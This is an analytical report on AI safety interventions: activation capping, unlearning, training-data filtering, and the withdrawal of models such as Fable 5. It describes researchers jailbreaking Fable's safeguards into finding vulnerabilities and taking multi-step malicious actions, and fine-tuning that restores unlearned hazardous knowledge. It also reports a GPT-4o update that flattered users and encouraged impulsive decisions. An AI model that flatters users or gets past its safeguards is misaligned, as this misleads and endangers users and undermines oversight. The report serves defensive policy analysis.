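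Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreaks that asked the model to take on a harmful persona, with no overall loss on four tests covering instructions, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is the best published balance between reducing harm and preserving ability among the methods described here. However, Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the cap partly for their scores on those tests, and Raj found that such choices often fail on new questions or other skills. Also, between 65% and 89% of the jailbreaks worked before capping, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working.

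Capping may also change more ordinary answers than its design suggests. Lu and colleagues set τ at about the average for normal assistant replies. If those replies are spread evenly around their average, the cap raises the values for about half of them, mostly by a little. Novelists may notice the change more, because requests for a particular authorial voice also move a model away from its assistant persona. None of the four tests measures the effect on fiction.

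*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that caps set on English text do not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal activation in another language lies below the English cap, capping would alter the ordinary answers that speakers of that language receive.

### Whether steering is narrow

Steering is about the smallest change one can make inside a model, often a single vector at a single layer. But always-on steering applies to every answer for every user, including the answer to a lawyer's question that no biology filter would flag.

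How narrowly conditional steering intervenes depends on its condition. If the condition is accurate, an operator could block the requests it detects, so steering the model towards refusal adds little. Steering is more useful when the operator wants a better answer rather than none. A person in distress may be worse off if a filter ends the conversation, whereas capping activations lets the model keep talking. When Lu and colleagues steered models towards the assistant self, the models usually still engaged with harmful questions but redirected them towards harmless answers.

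There is little evidence that companies use steering as a safeguard in their products. Anthropic named it as one of the possible methods behind Fable 5's short-lived hidden safeguard. Google has reportedly put probes into Gemini 2.5 Flash, but probes read activations without changing them. The experiments described here all used open-weight models, most of them far smaller than the leading commercial systems. It is still unknown whether steering would do less damage to larger models. An operator could study this at little risk by running steered copies on a sample of past requests and comparing the answers.

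## Unlearning and the removal of capabilities

Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the knowledge behind a dangerous answer is still there when the steering is turned off. A developer can instead try to produce a model that lacks the knowledge. Unlearning changes the weights of a trained model until it can no longer use that knowledge. Omission leaves the dangerous material out of the training data. Confinement includes the material but directs what the model learns from it into a small part of the network, which the developer can then delete.

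### How RMU scrambles dangerous text

The standard example of unlearning comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to the most dangerous facts but leave out the facts themselves, so a model that fails the questions probably lacks the dangerous facts too. The paper also introduced a method for lowering a model's score, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU).

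RMU retrains the model briefly on two kinds of text. On dangerous text, such as papers about modifying viruses, training reduces a forget loss:

L_forget = average ‖h_new − k·u‖².

Here h_new is the vector of activations at one chosen layer of the model being changed, u is a fixed random vector of length 1, and k sets the length of the target vector, ku. The loss is the squared distance between h_new and ku, averaged over tokens. Reducing it pushes the activations for every dangerous passage towards the same large, meaningless vector. If u were (0.6, 0.8) and k were 10, the activations for papers about two different viruses would both end up near (6, 8), leaving later layers little useful information.

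An earlier version of the method pushed activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues found that the effect came from making the activations larger, so a random direction worked just as well.

On ordinary text, training reduces a retain loss:

L_retain = average ‖h_new − h_old‖²,

where h_old is what the original model would have computed. This loss grows whenever the changed model departs from the original. RMU minimises the two together,

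L = L_forget + λ·L_retain,

and a larger λ protects ordinary text more strongly. For Zephyr 7B, a small open model, Li and colleagues set λ to 1,200. They changed the weights of only three layers, in at most 500 updates.

### Where the collateral cost falls

The table gives accuracy before and after RMU on the hazardous-knowledge questions and on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. Guessing would score 25%.

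| Test | Zephyr 7B | Yi 34B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7% → 31.2% | 75.3% → 30.7% | 74.8% → 34.0% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 44.0% → 28.2% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% → 57.1% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 68.2% → 67.1% |
| MMLU, college biology | 68.1% → 63.2% | 88.9% → 84.0% | 82.6% → 81.3% |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% |
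| MMLU, computer security | 65.0% → 45.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 80.0% → 58.0% |

RMU lowered scores on hazardous knowledge nearly to the level of guessing and scores on general knowledge by only one or two points. But Zephyr and Yi also lost all or nearly all of their measurable knowledge of introductory virology. Counting only the part of each score above the 25% expected from guessing, Zephyr lost a larger share of its introductory virology (97%) than of the hazardous biology RMU was meant to remove (84%).

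The overall MMLU score hides this because the test covers 57 subjects. If they all counted equally, Zephyr's losses in virology and computer security together would lower its average by about 0.8 points. A developer who checked only the average would conclude that the intervention was narrow.

Part of the damage comes from the choice of ordinary text. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia articles, so nothing in the training specifically protected harmless virology. They had collected harmless biology papers for this purpose, but RMU worked better when the ordinary text was clearly different from the hazardous text. When the two were similar, the model tended to relearn what it was supposed to lose.

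The damage to a neighbouring subject also depends on how separate it is from the one removed. When Li and colleagues removed economics from Zephyr, its econometrics score fell only from 45.6% to 41.2%. When they removed law, its jurisprudence score fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. They didn't try to remove hazardous chemistry, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

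### How easily the knowledge returns

In a test with only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt, RMU held up well against an automated jailbreak. The attack got an answer from the original Yi model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. RMU also lowered Zephyr's accuracy on 122 especially sensitive biology questions that Li and colleagues had kept private, so the removal wasn't limited to the published questions.

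However, Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning an unlearned model on cybersecurity text restored its score. They acknowledge that RMU may hide knowledge more than it erases it, since it alters only three layers. A company that keeps its weights private can keep fine-tuning from reversing the unlearning by applying unlearning last, after any fine-tuning it does for a customer. Once the weights are public, anyone can undo the unlearning by fine-tuning the model.

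The reversal can even be accidental. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking, a related method that also disrupts the activations that dangerous text produces. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text that was not selected for dangerous content quickly made the safeguard ineffective. A business that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents might restore the dangerous knowledge without realizing it.

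Newer methods may do better, but the usual tests are poorly suited to showing it. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) both test the removal of hazardous knowledge on Zephyr 7B, a model from 2023, and use MMLU accuracy to measure what the model keeps. A method could score well on MMLU and still erase the model's knowledge of virology.

### Leaving the material out of training

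Omitting hazardous documents from the training data avoids the problem of hidden knowledge because the model never acquires that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on a full set of documents and others on filtered versions. Their filter first looked for terms common in hazardous biology papers, such as "pathogen". The strictest version discarded every document with at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the main training documents. A milder version used a classifier to check suspicious documents in the final stage of training, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

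The filtered models did no better than chance on hazardous biology questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge more. Unlike the circuit-broken models, they still lacked the hazardous knowledge after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

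O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect finding good training text to be harder. The hazardous-knowledge questions and their associated texts cost over $200,000 to produce, and they are fairly harmless substitutes for truly dangerous material.

The filtering caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities, including common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge outside biology. That is good news for most users, but it doesn't show how much the filtering affects specialists. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of harmless biology with high-school and college questions, and they left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with the hazardous questions. A filter of this kind would probably do the most damage in those two subjects.

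Data filters also flag harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* had a precision of 44% when it caught 98% of the hazardous text, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Removing a harmless document from the training data disadvantages anyone who later asks the model about its contents, whereas a chat filter's false positive blocks only one exchange.

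Filtering hazardous material out of training data limits only what a model can recall. O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models 1,000 questions along with the scientific abstracts that contained the answers, and the models answered well. An agent that can search the web could therefore find much of the missing knowledge, although a person with the same search engine could find it too. Circuit breaking prevented this by impairing the model's ability to use hazardous abstracts it was given, which would also frustrate a scientist who wanted a summary. None of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

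Leaving material out of training data also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that models from another project, whose developers had filtered out toxic text, were not consistently harder to corrupt through fine-tuning. They suggest that filtering works when an ability depends on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and a model can be abusive without such knowledge.

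### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking ability is harder to limit by omitting training data, because much of the knowledge hacking requires is ordinary programming. In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data. Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33%.

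The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. That could matter to someone with a single target, particularly if the tasks the model can no longer do are the most dangerous ones, but it would matter much less to a criminal who can move on to the next target. If the test's success rates carried over to real systems, that criminal would need about 12% more attempts for each success.

The removal eliminated about a sixth of K3.1 Pro's gain in hacking ability over Kimi K3. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit. That was better than GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for cyber work as of June. If Moonshot's test is comparable to NIST's, publishing K3.1 Pro greatly increased what anyone could do with a downloaded model, even after the removal. The intervention would have been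 inadequate for any operator whose acceptable level of risk was close to Kimi K3's.

The effect was probably small because of where the skill came from. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. If Moonshot removed the attack material thoroughly, most of the rise from 33% to 81% came from training on other things, such as general programming. Filtering out more attack material would then achieve little, and lowering the score much further would require making the model worse at programming.

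Kimi K3 may have ended up weaker at hacking in a similar way, but by accident. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained it largely on answers from Claude, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic's classifiers block it. In that case, Anthropic's run-time filter also filtered the training data for Moonshot's model. This is conjecture, and K3.1 Pro's score suggests that any such protection doesn't last long once general ability improves.

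All three reported scores measure attack skill. No one seems to have published a comparison of how well K3.1 Pro finds and repairs flaws with and without the removed material, so the effect on defenders is unknown. The small drop in attack skill makes a large loss of defensive skill unlikely, but some defensive tasks, such as explaining malware, may rely on the removed text more than writing exploits does. Maier notes that Moonshot's announcement was a launch post, not a technical report, and that outsiders couldn't check its figures until the weights came out. Moonshot could test defensive skill by running both versions on the same repair and investigation tasks.

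Anthropic also used omission when it chose not to train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. Because Anthropic runs the model on its own servers, it can also add a classifier. If the model has less dangerous skill, the classifier can use a smaller safety margin, so it may block fewer harmless requests.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking, which can remove knowledge from a model even when some of the data is mislabelled. The method reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. In their largest model, this part was one of 32 attention heads (components that relate tokens to each other) and 64 of 4,096 other internal units.

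Training treats text in three ways, depending on its label:

- Text labelled as the unwanted subject can change only the reserved part.
- Some of the text labelled as ordinary passes through the model with the reserved part switched off, so the model learns to work without it.
- All remaining text, including any unwanted material that the labelling missed, trains the whole model normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The method still works when some text on the subject is unlabelled, because the model soon learns to handle that subject in the reserved weights, so the unlabelled text mostly changes those weights.

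Shilov and colleagues measured how much still leaks into the rest of the model by training small models on stories in English and Spanish, then removing the Spanish. In one run, the labelling missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model performed as well in Spanish as a normal model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of what the labelling had missed. The leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, though even the largest is tiny.

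They then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The masked model knew less biology than either. It kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the model with the wider filter, but less than the one with the narrower filter. Its general knowledge was slightly worse than that of an unfiltered model, a loss equivalent to wasting about 5% of the training compute.

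The table shows how much fine-tuning it took to bring each model's biology back to the level of an unfiltered model.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Omitting biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Omitting biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Knowledge that training kept out of the main network takes about seven times as long to restore as knowledge that RMU scrambled. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood retraining on more text, but they were 27 times larger and were tested with questions on a much narrower subject. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted biology text, because the models were too small for tests of dangerous ability. They expect masking, like omission, to offer less protection when someone supplies the missing information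 in the prompt.

Confinement has a major advantage for proportionality because a single training run produces two models, one with the reserved part and one without. The developer can release the reduced version to the public and let a vaccine laboratory use the full one.

### Removal compared with run-time filters

A classifier has to check every exchange for as long as the model is in use, whereas removal adds no computation once it is done. Removal also protects against jailbreaks that a classifier would miss, because a user can't extract information that the model doesn't contain. The table compares the methods on the points that matter most to an operator.

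| Method | Holds if the weights are public | Capability for verified users | Use after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | No, fine-tuning restores the knowledge | Needs a second model | A short training run, then tests for side effects |
| Omission | Yes, against moderate fine-tuning | Needs a second model or a restricted database | Needs retraining |
| Confinement | About as well as omission, in small models | Full version comes from the same run | Quick if the developer reserved a part for that subject, otherwise needs retraining |
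| Run-time classifier | No, the person running the model can leave it out | Operator can switch it off for them | Quick for a threshold, slower for a new classifier |

A classifier can't protect a model with public weights, because nobody can make a downloader run it. Omission may then be the least restrictive measure that works, short of not releasing the model. When a company runs the model on its own servers, a classifier that lets through most harmless virology is usually less restrictive than removal, so the company has to justify removal by the attacks the classifier misses.

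Removing a capability takes it from every user of the changed model, and the operator can't restore it for verified users by changing a setting. Li and colleagues propose serving the original model to approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, and the unlearned model to everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a database of the missing knowledge, which would make the model's ability to learn from supplied text an advantage. Both proposals require the operator to maintain and protect the more dangerous version, which brings back some of the risk that removal was meant to eliminate.

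Users of an unlearned model may get a worse answer without warning, as with Fable 5's hidden safeguard. Removing a capability also gives the developer no equivalent of a classifier's flags, which record attempted misuse and allow false positives to be counted.

Unlearning takes only a few hundred training updates, but preparation and testing make it a slower response to an incident than that number implies. The developer first has to collect text that represents the dangerous knowledge without covering too much else, and then test the model on neighbouring subjects one by one. An operator can tighten a classifier's threshold while this work goes on. If the weights are already public, releasing a new version does not change the copies people have downloaded.

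### When targeted removal is blunt

Unlearning affects a narrow range of behaviours only if the dangerous knowledge has few legitimate uses and little connection to knowledge that has many. Li and colleagues think the history of biological weapons programmes may meet this condition, because a model could lose that knowledge without becoming much worse at biology or at developing countermeasures. They are more doubtful about cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders mostly need the same knowledge.

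Where hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap, even precisely targeted unlearning can remove both. RMU targeted hazardous biology but also removed knowledge of introductory virology, for every user and every question. A broad classifier block on virology would affect the same people, but developers could send their questions to another model, make exceptions and narrow the block over time. If unlearning leaves a model guessing about a whole subject, it is at least as blunt as that block, however few weights it changed.

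## Withdrawing or shutting down a model

Stopping a model ends its harmless uses as well as its harmful ones, while removing a capability leaves the model working on everything else. But every kind of stop leaves something running, and an operator can stop much less than a whole model.

### What each kind of stop leaves running

The smallest shutdown stops one agent's work. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from the Salesforce company MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The product also blocks the credentials the agent needs to get into other systems. Halting the agent does not undo what it has already started, such as a computing job launched an hour earlier.

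| Kind of stop | What ends | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping one agent | That agent's task | Other agents, the model, and any jobs the agent has started |
| Disabling a feature | One function, such as image editing | The rest of the service, and any other route to the same function |
| Rollback | The current version | An earlier version, with whatever faults it had |
| Suspension | Access to the model for a time | The operator's other models, and often its own internal use |
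| Retirement | Access to the model for good | Stored weights, and any copies people have downloaded |

Retiring a model can burden people who rely on it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, then brought it back for paying users after protests. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but given ChatGPT's size, that was hundreds of thousands of people.

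### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Mythos is the same model with fewer safeguards, and only vetted security partners could use it. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the US government about the release several times and that the government had not objected.

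Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on Thursday and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios.

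Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. According to the Anthropic source, they did not explain the threat. The models stayed up, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department requiring it to bar foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from both models. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

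The order did not mention Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to Fable 5. It left its other models running, including Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

On 26 June the government let Anthropic reopen Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The public had used Fable for about three days before losing access for more than two weeks.

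### Whether the danger justified it

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said more specifically that the bypass had broken through the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities. He said the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*).

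Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weakest.

This is a good answer to what Amazon demonstrated, but the government could still worry about what else the bypass might unlock. The blogger thezvi compares this to worrying about a bear that gets out of its cage but eats only flowers. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi rejects the argument in this case and proposes a test. Testers would use the same technique to try to attack, through Fable, real unpatched software that Mythos can break into and weaker models can't. If Fable did no better than the weaker models, the bypass would add little danger. This test would have addressed the dispute much more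 directly than repeating Amazon's examples did.

The UK's AI Security Institute provided better evidence for the government's concern. One of its researchers said on 9 June that the institute had developed a jailbreak for single questions within hours, and after two more days could sometimes get Fable to take several malicious steps as an agent (SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026)). However, these attackers were experts, and it is unclear whether their work influenced the order. Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's AI testers later judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

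Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They feared that AI companies would remove capabilities that defenders rely on. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Defenders are well placed to judge this, but they also stood to lose a useful tool.

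The government's explanation also had gaps. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, yet restricted foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military uses the models made possible. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global (2026)).

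The bypass alone makes it harder to justify suspending Mythos as well, because it concerned Fable's safeguards. Suspending Mythos interrupted vetted companies that were using it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Officials also had a separate worry. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. But Anthropic had already cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request, a much narrower response than suspending the model.

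Anthropic's critics think it brought the order on itself. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. thezvi, who considers the government's technical case nonsense, also thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down while it argued. The tactical argument is persuasive in hindsight, since pausing Fable for a weekend might have kept Mythos running. But it was a lot to ask of a company that had 90 minutes and says it had no details of the threat.

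### How a limited order became a total one

The order applied to foreign nationals, but the suspension affected all users. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the practical effect "a global kill switch". An operator that can't tell which users an order covers must either disobey it or cut off everyone.

Checking every user's nationality would have avoided this, but hundreds of millions of people would have had to show identity documents in case a government issued such an order. Voluntary checks would burden far fewer people. A hospital or bank that would be seriously harmed by losing access could register in advance, and the operator could keep serving it during a partial suspension.

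Even that might not have worked under the June order. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so an American hospital would have had to keep its foreign staff off the model. Some of Anthropic's staff were also foreign nationals, and Rozenshtein warned that controls on the model could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix it.

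The government's letter of 26 June dealt with both problems. It exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. A narrower order was therefore possible, at least for Mythos, whose users Anthropic already knew.

The government may not have wanted a narrower order. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a call that Friday evening in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick the order meant the model couldn't be out. "That's the point," Lutnick replied. If the report is right, the government might have responded to a working nationality check by writing a broader order. Missing controls can still turn a limited order into a total one, but in this case they may have mattered less than the government's aim.

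### The classifier that replaced the suspension

Anthropic restored Fable with the classifier described earlier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* objects that the classifier leaves Fable's abilities in place and does nothing about undiscovered techniques.

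That objection also makes the suspension harder to defend. If the danger was that someone could get past Fable's safeguards, most of it remained on 1 July, because other bypasses were still possible. If the danger was this one technique, Anthropic could perhaps have sent a wide range of programming requests to Opus 4.8 while it built the classifier, which would have frustrated programmers but kept Fable available for other work. Besides the classifier, the government did gain Anthropic's promise of earlier access to new models and faster warnings about serious bypasses.

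Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false flags in routine coding, but Mercor, a company that tests AI models on professional work, ran the same tests before and after the suspension. Mercor published the June results in *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) and the later ones in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. Each score is the share of tasks Fable solved on the first attempt.

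| Test | June | After the return |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging from a running system's records | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Building and connecting software | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Both kinds of software work (APEX-SWE) | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| Professional-services work (APEX-Agents) | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The software score fell by almost 11 points, and debugging accounts for about 90% of that fall. The June score had a margin of error of ±6.2 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

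Mercor attributes the loss to the classifier but doesn't report how often it fired. The scores allow a rough estimate. In June, Fable was 26 points ahead of Opus 4.8 at debugging. If Opus did as well on the rerouted tasks as on the rest, and rerouting explains the whole 19.3-point fall, then Opus handled about three quarters of the debugging tasks. The share could be lower if switching models partway through a task also lowered the score. Mercor ran the June test before the public launch, so the safeguards may have differed in other ways.

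Either way, this is a large loss for people who were mostly repairing ordinary software. Fable still led the software test by 9.5 points, so users were better off than during the suspension. Anthropic says the September safeguards interrupt users less, partly because they allow searches for vulnerabilities, which were most of what Amazon had got Fable to do in June.

### A rollback at OpenAI

OpenAI had a much easier remedy when one of its updates went wrong. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

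Late on Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The company said this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

The prompt change was narrower because it kept the rest of the update. But the flattery came from training, and written instructions might not suppress it in every conversation. The rollback removed the faulty version altogether, and users lost only improvements they had received a few days earlier.

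OpenAI could also act before it understood the fault. It published a fuller explanation on 2 May, after the rollback. It thought several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its tests before release had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

A rollback works this well only if the operator has kept an earlier version ready to run and has good reason to trust it. The fault must also be new, because returning to a version with the same weakness would not fix the problem.

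### Grok and the national blocks

In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or nearly naked. Some of the images showed children. Grok posted many of the results publicly.

On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. This was a poor match for the harm because it restricted who could use the tools without restricting what they could make. Subscribers could still create images that undressed strangers, while free users lost harmless uses such as editing a picture of a dog. Free users could also still make images in Grok's separate app. A spokesperson for the British prime minister complained that the change had turned creating unlawful images into a premium service.

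Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing for anyone, including subscribers. The Philippines still moved to block Grok soon afterwards. All three had restored access by early February, after the company gave assurances.

The rule of 14 January was the proportionate measure as written, since it targeted the harmful edits and left the rest of Grok alone. If xAI had introduced it in the first days and it had worked, the blocks would have been hard to justify. A communications ministry can't retrain a model or adjust its filters, but it can tell internet providers to block a service. A block cuts off students and programmers along with the people making the images, and still misses anyone who connects through another country. Operators can intervene much more precisely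 than governments, so an operator that is slow to act makes a blunt intervention by someone else more likely.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping a model partway through a task can itself do damage. An agent moving customer records to a new database may have deleted some records from the old one but not yet written them to the new one. Stopping it at that point leaves the company worse off than if the agent had never started or had been allowed to finish.

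Withdrawing a model can break the services built on it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised the law firm's clients to look for sales platforms, internal tools and automated agents that called the suspended models, sometimes indirectly. Companies could switch to Opus 4.8, but some would first have to check it against their own rules and their promises to customers.

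According to SiliconANGLE, the British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies doing vital research had lost access overnight. He may be right about the number, but few could have come to depend on Fable in three days. The same suspension a year later could have done far more harm.

Many machines stopping at once can cause disruption, as Waymo's driverless cars did in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A power cut left about 130,000 customers without electricity and turned off traffic lights across the city. The cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that responses were delayed, and cars waited in the road with their hazard lights on, blocking traffic.

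Each car acted cautiously. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day, so the basic driving mostly worked. But the safeguard relied on a small number of people being free, and the power cut made hundreds of cars need them at once. An operator that has every agent pause and ask a person would have the same problem during a widespread fault.

Waymo suspended the service that evening. It said it had the cars pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in groups. This was a better way to stop the cars than switching off their engines, but it took longer.

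### What a safe stopping state requires

Automated-driving engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the chance of a crash when a trip can't continue. Stopping on the hard shoulder may qualify, but stopping in the middle of a junction usually does not. Which state is safe depends on where the system is and what it is doing, so the operator has to work it out before anything goes wrong.

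Safety standards for industrial machinery distinguish cutting power immediately from a controlled stop, in which the machine keeps its power until it stops moving. A controlled stop is better for a heavy blade that needs its motor to brake, but cutting power immediately is better if the control system has malfunctioned.

An operator shutting down an AI agent must decide whether to let it finish its work first. A well-behaved agent can finish the record it is writing, save a note of what remains and then stop. An agent that is attacking another company's computers should get no time to finish, and the operator can't trust it to clean up. Blocking its credentials, as MuleSoft's product does, also prevents it from repairing its half-finished work. The operator therefore needs a person or a separate program that can read the log and complete or reverse that work.

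Designers can make an agent easier to shut down safely by splitting its work into steps that either happen completely or not at all, as banks do with transfers. An agent that moves one record at a time, and deletes the original only after checking the copy, is safe to interrupt almost anywhere. Some tasks, such as running a chemical process or monitoring patients, have no safe stopping point. A company that uses an agent for these tasks needs staff or a simpler system that can take over at once, and it has to rehearse the handover.

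The people who depend on a model also need to prepare. They should know which of their systems use it and should test a substitute in advance. The operator can help by giving notice when the danger allows, and by withdrawing the model from customers in groups so that they don't all need the same support staff at once.

### The case for shutdown

Despite these drawbacks, shutdown has advantages over narrower interventions, including speed. Anthropic disabled two models within five hours of receiving the order, whereas the classifier that replaced the suspension took about two weeks.

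Withdrawal is also easy to verify, because anyone with an account can send Fable a request and see whether it responds. Checking that a classifier blocks 99% of attacks takes skilled testers, and a classifier can be off without anyone noticing, as happened with Anthropic's contractors. Verifying a withdrawal is a little harder for business customers because an outside provider may keep sending requests to a suspended model, as Greenberg Traurig warned.

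The main advantage of shutdown is that it works even when nobody understands why a model is doing harm. In that situation, any narrower intervention relies on a guess about the cause, and operators can train a classifier only against a danger they can describe. This argument is strongest for agents that act on their own, because a fault in one may exist in every copy.

Whether a temporary suspension is worth its cost depends partly on how long the danger lasts. Let h be the harm a suspension prevents each day beyond what narrower measures would, c the legitimate use lost each day, F the one-off damage from stopping, and D the number of days until a narrower fix is ready. Suspending is better than waiting if

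D(h − c) > F.

Suppose h is 3 and c is 1, in whatever unit the operator uses. If an abrupt stop causes 10 units of damage, a suspension is worthwhile only if the fix is more than five days away. If a safe stopping state cuts that damage to 1, even a one-day suspension is worthwhile. Good stopping procedures therefore make it reasonable to stop sooner, on weaker evidence and for less time.

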